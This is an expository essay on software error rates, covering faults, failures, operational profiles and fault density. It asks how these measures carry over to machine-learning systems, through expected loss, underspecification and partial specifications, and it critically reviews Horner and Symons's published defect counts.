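# Error rates in software engineering and what they mean for reliability claims about machine-learning systems

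## Faults, failures and the rates that count them

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by some measure of size or exposure. Software engineers use several, such as defects per thousand lines of code, failures per hour of running and failures per request. These rates help them decide when to stop testing, what to promise a customer and whether a program may control an aircraft or a reactor. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) dates the first statistical models of software failure to the early 1970s.

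Developers of machine-learning systems now make claims of the same form. A learned model is also a program, but its behaviour comes largely from parameters fitted to examples during training, and usually nobody has specified what it should do with each input. Whether an error rate means the same thing for such a system as for a hand-written program depends on what is counted and what that count is divided by.

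### Specification, fault and failure

A specification is the written statement of what a system must do. A failure is an occasion when the system does not behave as its users required. A fault is a defect in the code or design, such as a wrong sign in a formula or a case the programmer forgot, and it may never cause a failure.

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), describe how the one leads to the other. A fault lies dormant until some input activates it. Once active, it puts part of the system's internal state wrong, and if the wrong value travels as far as the output, the system fails. The chain can break at any link. A program may store a wrong temperature and then overwrite it before any other part of the program reads it, in which case there was an active fault and no failure. (Avižienis and colleagues reserve the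 word "error" for the wrong internal state, a much narrower use than the everyday one, in which "error rate" covers counts of faults and counts of failures alike.)

Fault counts and failure counts are therefore not interchangeable. One fault can produce ten thousand failures in an afternoon, or none in twenty years. In large programs, the faults that survive testing tend to be ones that rarely cause failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of them need an intricate combination of internal state and outside requests to activate them, which makes them hard to reproduce.

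Definitions of failure differ on what a failure departs from. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count a failure whenever a run's outputs do not conform to the requirements. Lyu counts one when the user perceives that the program no longer delivers the expected service. The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose the specification of a heating controller omits the case in which the temperature sensor stops reporting. The controller follows the specification exactly, and the house freezes. Avižienis and colleagues class this as a failure and place the fault in the specification. They accept that people may therefore recognise a failure only after the event, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. Even for conventional software, then, the written specification does not always settle whether a failure has occurred.

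### How a fixed program comes to have a failure probability

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in one sense software reliability is meaningless, since a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, make the same concession, noting that a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. For this to hold, "input" has to include the stored state and the timing as well as whatever the user typed.

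A program is fixed, but its failures are random because nobody can fully predict which inputs it will receive in real use, and only some inputs activate a fault. Littlewood and Strigini add a second source of uncertainty. Nobody knows where the remaining faults are, since an engineer who knew which untried inputs would fail would repair the program.

The idea fits in one line of mathematics. Let *q(x)* be the probability that the next input is *x*, and let *w(x)* be 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

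*p* = Σ *q(x)* · *w(x)*,

with the sum running over all possible inputs. The program and its requirements fix *w*. The users and the surroundings fix *q*, which engineers call the operational profile: the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use the system. In practice the list of possible inputs is far too long to write out, so engineers group similar ones into operations and estimate a probability for each. Where the order of events matters they may use a richer description. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a usage model that lists the states a user can be in and gives a probability to each allowable step from one state to the next (a Markov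 chain, in the language of statistics).

Some engineers reject this reasoning. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the claim that software failures occur randomly. They point out that standards bodies disagree about the statistical techniques, which are allowed by IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, but not by DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Tudor had raised the matter seven years earlier on a mailing list for safety engineers, where he objected that the environment is random rather than the software. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, quoted the remark and replied, "Exactly." The two sides therefore agree at least on where the randomness lies. If it lies entirely in the environment, a failure probability belongs to a program together with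 an operational profile, and a figure given without its profile has no definite meaning, which users of these figures often neglect.

In the same thread, Ricque (2015) raised a different complaint, that any probability of failure merges failures with different causes. A system can fail because the program departs from its specification, because the specification did not foresee the input, or because of a problem in the hardware. This is true, and how much it matters depends on how the number is used. The merged figure suits a passenger, who wants to know how often the system fails from any cause, but it is of little help to an engineer who has to repair the system and needs the causes separately.

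### The rates, and a conversion between them

Fault density is the number of faults per line, or more usually per thousand lines, of code. It is a property of the program's text, so stating it does not require running the program. A published density, however, includes only *known* faults. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* lists further difficulties with the measure. Some organisations count every known fault, while others count only the failures that users report after release. Different rules for counting lines can change the measured size of the same program by a factor of up to five. The industry also uses "fault rate", "fault density" and "failure rate" almost interchangeably. This is the most serious problem because the terms, strictly used, have different denominators.

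Failure probability, the *p* of the formula above, is the chance that one demand, input or task drawn from actual use ends in failure. Failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, or per mile for vehicles. (Musa and Ackerman call the hourly figure "failure intensity".) Which measure is used normally depends on how the system operates. A flight-control program runs continuously, and Littlewood and Strigini report that such systems in civil airliners are usually required to have a probability of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per hour. A protection system in a nuclear plant sits idle until the reactor enters a potentially dangerous state, and some of these systems are required to fail no more than once in ten thousand demands.

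Littlewood and Strigini call the second requirement relatively modest. The two requirements have different units, so comparing them requires knowing how often demands occur. If the plant needs its protection system once a year, one failure in ten thousand demands is one in ten thousand years, or roughly one in 88 million hours. The second requirement is then weaker by a factor of about eleven, rather than the hundred thousand you get by ignoring the units.

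If a system receives *K* inputs per hour at a steady pace and each causes a failure with probability *p*, the expected number of failures per hour is *K* × *p*. For example, if a program has a failure probability of one in a million per input and receives 10 inputs a second, it handles 36,000 inputs an hour. The expected number of failures is 36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036 an hour, or about one every 28 hours. At one input a minute, the same program would fail about once every 16,700 hours, or nearly two years. The same failure probability may therefore be very good or far too high, depending on how often inputs arrive.

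Butler and Finelli go on to derive the probability that a system fails at least once in *t* hours. If *p* stays constant and the inputs are independent of one another, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which for small *p* is very nearly 1 − e^(−*Kpt*). In the example it comes to 3.5 percent for one hour and about 30 percent for ten. They also run the calculation backwards. A requirement of no more than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, at 10 inputs a second, leaves room for a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, or one failure in some 360 trillion inputs. (Whether any amount of testing could confirm such a figure is another matter.)

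The assumption of independence is questionable. Consecutive readings from an aircraft's sensors are nearly identical, so an input that activates a fault will probably have neighbours that activate it too. This clustering does not change the expected number of failures, *K* × *p*, but it does change the chance of an hour without any failure. If the failures in the example always came in bursts of 36, the average would still be 0.036 an hour, but the system would run for about a thousand hours between bursts.

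A 1991 American National Standards Institute standard, quoted by Lyu, defines software reliability as the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated length of time in a stated environment. Reliability therefore has a value only for a given duration and operational profile. With a constant failure rate λ, the reliability over *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so the program in the example has a reliability of 0.965 over one hour, 0.70 over ten and 0.03 over a hundred. Musa and Ackerman give a sample claim that a program has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure, which corresponds to a failure rate of at most about five per million hours.

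A program that nobody runs never fails, so a failure rate per calendar hour improves whenever the machine is idle. Measuring failures per hour of processor time avoids this problem. Lack of use can also lower a fault count. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* relays a report from Hewlett-Packard about a number of systems with no recorded defects after release, which turned out never to have been used.

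### Two faults in a toy program

A 1,000-line program that calculates parcel postage might have two faults. Fault A misprices every parcel to Ireland, which is one parcel in a hundred. Fault B misprices parcels of one exact weight to one small island, which is one parcel in a million. The fault density is two per thousand lines, and the failure probability is 0.010001 per parcel, nearly all of it from fault A.

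Suppose a programmer has time to repair only one fault. Repairing either fault halves the fault density, but repairing B barely changes the failure probability, while repairing A divides it by ten thousand. Suppose the programmer then repairs A in a hurry and introduces two new faults, C and D, each affecting a different parcel in every million, while the program stays at 1,000 lines.

| Version | Faults present | Faults per 1,000 lines | Failure probability |
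|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B | 2 | 0.010001 |
| B repaired | A | 1 | 0.010000 |
| A repaired | B | 1 | 0.000001 |
| A repaired carelessly | B, C, D | 3 | 0.000003 |

The careless repair raises the fault density by half and cuts the failure probability by a factor of more than three thousand. Anyone judging the versions by fault density would rank this one last, but customers would find it much better than the original. The failure probability can also change even if the code doesn't. If the firm wins a large Irish client and one parcel in ten now goes to Ireland, the original program fails ten times as often as before.

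Real programs show the same unevenness. Butler and Finelli reproduce measurements that Nagel and Skrivan made on a program as they removed its faults one by one. With one fault removed, the program still failed on 98 percent of inputs. Removing the second fault cut this to 10.7 percent, and removing the third cut it to 0.26 percent, a 41-fold drop. Removing the fourth cut it only to 0.21 percent. Each step lowered the number of faults by one, so that number alone could not be used to predict whether users would notice the change.

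### The same words for learned systems

Test error is the share of examples that a learned model gets wrong in a held-out test set, which is kept apart from training. It resembles a failure probability because the formula for *p* requires only a distribution of inputs and a verdict on each output, however the program was made. A labelled test set supplies a sample from that distribution and a version of those verdicts. Fault density is harder to apply to learned models. Engineers can count faults in the ordinary code around a model, but a trained network has no line they could identify as defective. They therefore mostly have to describe how good the model is in terms of its failures.

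Official guidance has adopted that vocabulary too. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, applies an engineering definition of reliability to AI systems: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. It asks developers to measure accuracy on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, which amounts to asking for the operational profile. But NIST's companion guide, *Measure*, warns that AI brings new failure modes and a dependence on training data that traditional software does not have.

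A test error alone does not give a reliability in this sense, because a test set does not measure operating time. Some software reliability models have the same limitation. They measure reliability as the ratio of successful runs to all runs, which is the same quantity as a classifier's accuracy. Lyu sets these models aside, partly because runs differ widely in length and partly because the result does not combine with the time-based figures for hardware. Converting a test error into a claim about an hour of operation requires the rate at which inputs arrive and some assurance that the test set resembles them. An image classifier with a test error of 1 percent, processing 10 images a second, would give 360 wrong outputs an hour if the images in use were like those in the test. How many of the 360 would count as failures of the larger system depends on what that system does with a single wrong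 output, which the test error does not measure.

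## Error against a specification and error against a distribution

Judging an output wrong requires a standard. For hand-written software, the usual standard is the specification. In *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, Horner and Symons (2019) define a software system as having a software error if it does not satisfy its specification. A specification, as they use the term, leaves open how the system is to meet its requirements.

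This definition separates the specification from the software, so the heating controller that let the house freeze has no software error, although Avižienis and colleagues would record a failure. The definition also doesn't measure how often software goes wrong. A postage program that misprices one parcel in a million violates its specification just as much as one that misprices every parcel. To get a rate, an engineer has to count the separate defects, as Horner and Symons do when they report one to two per hundred lines of code, or weight the wrong outputs by how often they occur.

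### Primiero's taxonomy

Horner and Symons also wanted finer distinctions between errors than they found in the empirical literature, so they took them from *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems* (2014) by the logician Primiero. Primiero sorts errors by where they arise between a goal and the procedure meant to reach it. Mistakes lie in the description or design of the problem. Failures lie in the rules a procedure uses, or in the resources those rules need. Slips occur when a rule suits the goal but somebody applies it clumsily or wastefully. Each has a conceptual form, which concerns definitions, and a material form, which concerns construction and execution. The examples in the table are Primiero's, slightly simplified.

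| Type | Conceptual | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Requiring division by 3 without remainder, but admitting numbers that are not multiples of 3 | Testing for divisibility by 2 in a function meant to detect multiples of 3 |
| Failure | Applying to "A or B" a rule of logic that holds only for "A and B" | Using a variable that nobody has declared |
| Slip | Running a check on a less suitable range of inputs than the task allows | Proving every theorem by contradiction, even where induction would be neater |

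Primiero's "failure" is a flaw in a procedure. Outside this taxonomy, the word still has its engineering meaning, an event. One type of error can cause another. For example, if a designer forgets to rule out division by zero (a mistake), the running program may search for a value that does not exist (a failure).

When Horner and Symons compared Primiero's taxonomy with the categories that engineers had been counting, they found that every memory-management error was a material failure and that some of Primiero's types had no clear counterpart. Nobody yet knows whether finer sorting leads programmers to make fewer errors. Horner and Symons sketch a classroom experiment to test this. Two student teams build the same software, with one team counting all misunderstandings of the specification as a single category and the other sorting them into subtypes.

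The taxonomy assumes a stated goal and a procedure that either reaches it or doesn't, and Primiero explicitly leaves out statistical errors. That exclusion matters for learned systems. A spam filter's designers may have described the problem well, chosen a sound learning method and run it correctly, but the filter may still miss one spam message in fifty. It is hard to say which of the six cells that error belongs in.

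### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) ask in *On malfunctioning software* whether a program can malfunction the way a car or a camera can, and they distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An item dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an unwanted and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

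"On Malfunctioning Software" argues that a copy of a program can neither dysfunction (fail to do what it is supposed to do) nor misfunction (do it but with unwanted side effects). On sound hardware every copy behaves alike, so no copy can fall short of the others. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy reliably adds, and the error belongs to the design. A program type can misfunction, but only by comparison with another. A word processor that restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text misfunctions because a comparable word processor could do the same work without restarting.

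de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the claim that every apparent software malfunction comes down to either hardware or design error. They trace it to two presuppositions about software and its makers, one of which they call "complete control". Learned models put that presupposition under more strain. Their designers choose the data, the training objective and the network's structure, but they never write the mapping from inputs to outputs. If a network misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1, every copy misreads it, so the argument of Floridi and colleagues still clears the individual copy. It is much harder to say which design decision was the error.

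Their condition that a misfunction must be avoidable is also useful here. A squealing belt makes a petrol car defective because comparable cars run without the squeal, but exhaust fumes do not as long as every comparable car produces them. If we extend this condition to models, a wrong output that no available model could avoid is a limit of the technology, and it becomes a defect once a model that avoids it exists at a similar cost.

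### Expected loss

Machine-learning researchers define a model's error without a specification. They assume that inputs *x* and correct answers *y* come in pairs from some probability distribution *P(x, y)*. They then choose a loss function ℓ, which assigns a number to how bad the model's answer *f(x)* is when the correct answer is *y*. The model's error is its expected loss,

*R(f)* = Σ *P(x, y)* · *ℓ(f(x), y)*,

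with the sum running over all possible pairs. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *R(f)* is then the probability of a wrong answer, and it can be rewritten as

*R(f)* = Σ *q(x)* · *e(x)*,

where *q(x)* is the probability of input *x* and *e(x)* is the chance that the correct answer for *x* differs from *f(x)*. This is almost the formula for the failure probability of a program, *p* = Σ *q(x)* · *w(x)*. The only difference is that *w(x)* had to be 0 or 1, while *e(x)* can lie anywhere in between. If every input has exactly one correct answer, and *q* is the operational profile, the two formulas coincide.

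The loss function serves as a partial specification because it defines which errors matter and how much. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, screening model A misses 2 tumours and raises 30 false alarms, while model B misses 5 tumours and raises 10 false alarms. If all errors count equally, B is better, with 15 errors against 32. If a missed tumour is as bad as 20 false alarms, A's weighted total is 2 × 20 + 30 = 70 and B's is 5 × 20 + 10 = 110, so A is better. The data cannot determine which weighting is right, so somebody has to choose one, just as somebody has to write the requirements for a conventional program.

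### Unavoidable errors and intermittent ones

The chance *e(x)* is a fraction whenever identical inputs can have different correct answers. Suppose a model predicts from hospital records which patients will return within a month, and 30 percent of the patients with a certain record do return. The model does best by answering "no" for all of them, and it will still be wrong for 30 percent. The Bayes error is the lowest expected loss that any model could reach. It is irreducible only for a given kind of input. Adding a blood test to the record could lower it by splitting the group into patients who nearly always return and patients who hardly ever do.

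A hand-written rule that used the same record would face the same limit, so irreducible error is a property of the task. It is more common with learned models because people tend to use machine learning for tasks where nobody knows an exact rule.

Language models add randomness of their own. They produce text piece by piece, and operators usually let them draw each piece at random, in proportion to probabilities that the model computes. The same prompt can then get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time. This holds for language models only if "input" includes the random numbers used in the draws, which is a legitimate extension because "input" already had to include stored state and timing. In practice it is simpler to average over the draws, so that *w(x)* becomes the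 chance of failure for each prompt, such as 0.2 for a prompt that fails on one attempt in five.

Uncertain answers and random outputs both produce fractional error rates, but they call for different remedies. In the hospital example, a model that always answers "no" is wrong for 30 percent of patients. A model that answers "yes" at random 30 percent of the time, to match the true frequency, is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The extra 12 percentage points come from the model's randomness. An operator can remove them by always taking the likelier answer, but no such setting removes the other 30 points.

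People may also disagree about what counts as a failure in a generative model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) evaluate the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, as well as the answer itself. They count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. If the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the question to a human, they count that as a success. Someone who checked only the final answers against an answer key would probably score both cases the opposite way.

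### Does the notion of a bug carry over?

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares two functions. The first computes tax deductions, and its description cites the relevant part of the tax code, so one person can write the function and another can test it against that text. The second has the description "Return the text spoken within the audio file". A tester can learn the function's purpose from this, but not when an implementation is correct or good enough. Kästner argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot specify such functions. They therefore have no basis for calling the model correct, and can ask only whether it works well enough on average or within a particular system.

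Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. In an earlier essay, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*, Kästner compares training a model to working out a specification, with data in place of interviews. Evaluating the model is then validation. A wrong output shows that the model fits the problem imperfectly, and there is no mismatch between code and requirement for a programmer to find. The training code can still have ordinary bugs, but Kästner notes in his lecture slides on *Model Quality* that a model can also be poor when programmers have implemented the learning algorithm exactly to specification.

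This argument is about half right. The everyday word "bug" covers both a wrong output and a defect that somebody can find and repair. The idea of a wrong output applies to learned models without much trouble. If a doctor says "hypertension" and the transcript has "hypotension", the transcript is wrong, and a listener can tell without a general definition of correct transcription.

The idea of a defect that can be repaired on its own mostly does not carry over to machine-learning systems. A programmer can correct the price of parcels to Ireland without changing the price of any others. Retraining a speech model on more medical recordings, however, may change millions of parameters at once, and the new model may get words wrong that the old one got right. Pan and colleagues accept retraining as a form of repair but warn that evidence about the old configuration may no longer be valid after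 a change.

The tax example also makes conventional software look better specified than it is. Kästner grants that comprehensive formal specifications are rare and that engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete ones. His slides cite a 1982 paper by Weyuker on programs whose right answer is unknown. For example, developers of a program that simulates next century's climate can check the equations and the code, but they have no reference answer to compare the output with.

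Other researchers see much more continuity between conventional software and machine learning. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) keep the engineering definition almost unchanged. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. They distinguish this from accuracy on a fixed dataset, which may not resemble what users will ask. The argument for continuity is that the probability of software failure has always depended on how people use the program, so machine learning changes only the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right. Outputs are now checked against a label or by a judge (a person or another model) instead of against the requirements.

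The formulas for error against a specification and error against a distribution have the same form, but the available evidence differs. A requirement such as "multiply the weight by the rate for the destination" determines the correct result for every possible parcel. An engineer can check the code against it and sometimes prove that the two agree. A set of labels covers only the labelled examples, and some of those labels may be wrong. For everything else, the evaluator has to rely on sampling or find another way to judge the output. Failure probabilities therefore apply to learned models too, but checking code against a specification, one of the main ways of establishing those probabilities for conventional software, mostly doesn't.

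### Different models with the same test error

The gap between labelled examples and a general requirement leads to a practical problem that D'Amour and colleagues named in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The models had nearly equal test errors but behaved differently on inputs chosen to stress them. In one case, the models looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the stress test used a type of camera absent from training.

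Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans and used children's scans as the healthy comparison group. The models learned to distinguish adults from children. Suppose, to simplify, that every ill patient in such a dataset is an adult and every healthy one is a child. A model that detects the disease perfectly from the lungs and a model that only distinguishes adults from children would both have zero expected loss on that distribution, so no test set drawn from it, however large, could tell them apart. On a ward of adults, half of them ill, the first model would still make no errors, while the second would label everyone ill and be wrong about half the patients.

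Two conventional programs written to the same specification can also behave differently in cases it doesn't cover. But an engineer who notices such a gap can add a requirement to the specification, and a programmer can then implement it. For a learned model, the gaps are all the distinctions missing from the training and test data, and nobody has a list of them.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) examines a related gap in the instructions that developers write for language models. It found that models often met requirements that the prompt had left out. This behaviour was fragile, however, and underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to get worse results when the model or prompt changed.

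### Inputs that ordinary users almost never send

An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model fail, for instance by changing the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice. Such inputs may be easy to construct and yet have almost no probability in ordinary use. If all of them together have a probability of one in a billion, they add at most one in a billion to the expected loss, even if the model fails on every one. If an attacker then starts sending one in every thousand of the model's inputs and always succeeds, those inputs alone contribute 0.001, a million times as much as before, although the model has not changed.

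Conventional software has the same problem. Hardly any customer types a 5,000-character name into a web form, but an intruder may do so to overflow the memory set aside for the name. A failure probability applies to the users in its operational profile, not to someone who looks for failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore treat security as a separate property that requires analysing who might attack and how. Pan and colleagues instead want to include adversarial conditions in the operating envelope, their term for the stated conditions under which a reliability claim applies. Either approach can work if the claim states whether its figure allows for attackers. Treating security separately seems safer when nobody can estimate how often attacks will occur, because any probability assigned to them would be a guess.

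### Partial specifications

Nobody can write down what a speech or language model should do with every input, but it is often possible to specify part of its behaviour. A bank can require that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. The developer of a film-review classifier can require that its output stays the same when one actor's name replaces another's. An image classifier might have to give the same answer after any sufficiently small change to a picture, a requirement precise enough for mathematicians to attempt to prove that a model meets it. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues propose "capabilities" as another way to specify part of a model's expected behaviour.

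Many of these requirements can be tested without labels. If replacing only the actor's name in a review changes the verdict from positive to negative, the tester knows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, without having to decide which. This is a failure in the conventional sense, a departure from a written requirement, so Horner and Symons's definition applies to it unchanged. According to *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), developers still lack a systematic process for working out the requirements for a machine-learning system from the needs of the people it affects.

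Partial specifications can rule a model out, but they cannot show that it is good. A film-review classifier that answers "positive" to everything meets the requirement that changing an actor's name must not change the verdict. A credit model that gives every applicant the same score meets the requirement that a higher income must not lower the score. To find out how often a model's answers are right, the developer still needs examples with known answers, drawn from something close to actual use.

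## Faults counted per line of code

By 1969, software engineers had noticed that the number of faulty instructions in a system grows mainly with its size. If faults occur at a steady rate per line, a manager can estimate, before anyone runs a new program, how many faults it contains. Horner and Symons reviewed the published counts to find out what that rate is and whether it has changed.

### A review of forty years of counts

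They searched the abstracts in one journal, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, from 1970 onwards and examined about 100 papers that mentioned "software error" or "errors in software". They kept a paper only if it reported error rates for at least five projects, a broad range of error types and a variety of applications. Eleven papers qualified. Horner then ran splint, a program that scans C code for suspicious constructions without executing it, on the Linux operating system excluding its kernel (the core that controls the hardware).

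The eleven sources used more than 100 names for types of error, with almost no overlap. Horner and Symons regrouped them into misunderstandings of the specification (the most frequently reported type), faulty logic, numerical errors such as lost precision, and errors in managing memory. For each source, they also recorded the average share of lines that contained an error. Three sources, published between 1978 and 1981, gave 3 errors per hundred lines. Six others gave 2 per hundred, as did Horner's scan of Linux. A study of banking software gave 1, and a study of operating-system kernels gave 0.5.

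Horner and Symons conclude that average error rates agree well, at about one to two errors per hundred lines of code, whatever the application. They also conclude that the rate has stayed roughly constant for nearly forty years, despite the profession's efforts to lower it. In their view, even software tested as much as is practicable contains about one error per hundred lines, so a million-line program would go into service with about 10,000 faults.

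### How well the twelve figures support the conclusion

The averages agree partly because they are coarse. Most are whole numbers per hundred lines, so true rates of 1.6 and 2.4 would both appear as 2. Ten of the twelve are 2 or 3, and the unweighted mean of all twelve is 2.0, so "about one" is hard to justify from the data. One of the 2s is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Three of the eleven published sources are by Capers Jones and may not be independent.

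Only three of the figures come with a standard deviation. The banking software has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.1, and the other two each have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With a spread that wide, the average is a poor guide to the number of faults in any particular program.

The claim that the error rate has stayed constant is even weaker. The five sources from 1978 to 1981 average 2.6 errors per hundred lines, and the seven later figures average 1.6, a drop of more than a third. But these figures can't establish a trend in either direction, because all twelve come from different methods, and the later sources cover different kinds of software and may have counted errors differently.

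It is also unclear how Horner and Symons chose the sources on the list. One is an internal company memo about a single naval sensor system, which hardly meets the requirement for five projects and a variety of applications. None of the eleven works cited beside the rates appeared in the journal they searched. This may be because they allowed papers to report rates by citing other literature, but another researcher could not repeat the selection from their description.

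The timing of the count also matters, because developers may still have time to remove faults counted at the end of testing, whereas those counted in operation have already reached users. In the caption to their table, Horner and Symons date the rates to the completion of system test, the last round of testing before release, but in the text they write that the rates are those found after the software became operational. The banking figure is a ten-year total.

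Horner's own measurement does not fit the definition of a software error that he and Symons use, because splint applies general rules about C code and does not compare a program with its specification. Some of its warnings about Linux concerned conversions between number types, which can be harmless if, for instance, the number is always small enough to fit. Horner and Symons do not report checking the warnings by hand, so the figure of 2 per hundred lines is a rate of warnings, and nobody knows how many of them were faults. It is also the only figure later than 2014, and without it the series ends at 0.5.

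### Densities in released code

The figures in the review range from 5 to 30 faults per thousand lines, the more common unit. Published fault densities for released code are mostly lower, often much lower.

Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute estimated that a typical million-line program ships with about 6,000 defects, or 6 per thousand lines, according to an article on the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp. A writer in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's puts delivered defects at about one per thousand lines for "level-5" organisations, which hold the top grade in a widely used scheme for rating how disciplined a development process is.

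The lowest figures come from static analysers, programs such as splint that examine code without running it. Coverity, a company that sells one, has scanned hundreds of open-source projects. Linux Today's *Analyzing 450 Million Lines of Software Code* (2013) gives Coverity's averages as 0.69 defects per thousand lines for open-source code and 0.68 for its customers' proprietary code. An earlier round of scans found 0.127 defects per thousand lines in the Linux 2.6 kernel and 0.024 in the file-sharing program Samba, according to TechWeb's *Open Source Quality Improving, But Development Assumptions Need Revising*.

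These counts also come from tools and have the same weakness as Horner's. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) went further and checked every report. They wrote programs to search the Linux kernel for a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after releasing it or taking a lock twice. In version 2.4.1, which has 2.09 million lines, they got about 700 reports and judged 569 to be real faults. That is 0.27 confirmed faults per thousand lines, about an eighteenth of the figure for kernels in Horner and Symons's review.

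| Code | Items in the count | Per 1,000 lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven published sources | Errors of many types | 5 to 30 | Horner and Symons |
| Linux without its kernel | Unchecked splint findings | 20 | Horner and Symons |
| Typical million-line program | Defects left after system test | 6 | Humphrey, in gihyo.jp |
| Programs from level-5 organisations | Delivered defects | 1 | Dr. Dobb's |
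| Open-source projects | Defects found by Coverity's tool | 0.69 | Linux Today |
| Linux kernel 2.4.1 | Confirmed faults of a dozen kinds | 0.27 | Palix and colleagues |
| Linux kernel 2.6 | Defects found by Coverity's tool | 0.127 | TechWeb |
| Samba | Defects found by Coverity's tool | 0.024 | TechWeb |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some of this gap must reflect real differences in quality, since Samba and a 1970s sensor system had different developers, tools and users. But much of the gap could arise even if everyone had examined the same program.

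### What moves the number

Suppose that a program contains *D* faults per thousand lines at the moment when somebody counts them. The count includes only certain kinds of fault, which make up a share *k* of the total, and the search finds a share *s* of those. If the final list also contains *a* false alarms per thousand lines, the published density is

*D* · *k* · *s* + *a*.

Suppose *D* is 6 faults per thousand lines, Humphrey's figure. A tool that looks for kinds of fault that make up a fifth of the total, finds half of those and raises no false alarms would report 0.6 per thousand lines, close to Coverity's average. A cruder tool that finds the same faults but adds 19.4 false alarms per thousand lines would report 20, the figure for splint on Linux. The shares are invented, but they show that the same code could produce reported densities of both 0.6 and 20. The low figures for released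 software therefore do not refute Horner and Symons, and a low figure from a static analyser does not show that a program has few faults.

*D* depends on when defects are counted. In Humphrey's account of the million-line program, the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) catches about half of the original defects and leaves 50,000. Testing the parts separately leaves 25,000, testing them together leaves 12,000, and system test leaves 6,000. The density falls from about 100 per thousand lines to 6 before release, even though the definition of a defect stays the same. The blog post *quality attitude* (2011) gives similar figures for an earlier stage. One group of developers introduced an average of 120 defects per thousand lines, and the best tenth of them introduced 29. Most large programs have 10 to 20 per thousand when they enter system test. This matches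 Horner and Symons's one to two per hundred, so their rate may describe programs that have not yet been through system test.

The definition of a fault changes *k*. Palix and colleagues repeated a 2001 study by Chou and others, who had reported 1,025 faults in the same version of the kernel. In the ten categories of fault that both teams searched for, Chou's team found 1,007 and Palix's found 569, even though Palix's team covered the whole kernel and Chou's had concentrated on code for one family of processors. But Palix's team found more inconsistent assumptions about whether a pointer is empty, 257 against 69. Chou's team described its rules in words but did not publish the programs that applied them, and its database of results is no longer available, so nobody can now work out exactly why the counts differ. If two expert teams with the same list of fault types can differ by a factor of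 nearly two, counts by people with different lists are barely comparable. *Software Error Analysis* (Peng and Wallace, 1993), an official guide to the subject, did not try to separate "defect", "error" and "fault", because usage varied among the standards.

Search effort changes *s*. For a program without an analyser, users do most of the searching after release, which takes time. The faults that Palix and colleagues tracked in Linux 2.6 had a median life of 1.5 to 2.2 years, so counting only those fixed within a year of their introduction would miss more than half.

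Sources also differ in what they count as a line. Horner and Symons count each statement as a line. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software 2008* (2008) leaves out comments and blank lines, and counts a line with several statements as one. Horner and Symons also tabulate the share of *lines* in error, which could count a single fault three times if it spreads over three lines. The error rate also depends on which modules are included. The blog post *defect density* reproduces figures that Basili and Perricone published in 1984 for a Fortran program of 90,000 lines. The program's smallest modules, of up to 50 lines, had 16 errors per thousand lines, or 65 if modules without errors are left out.

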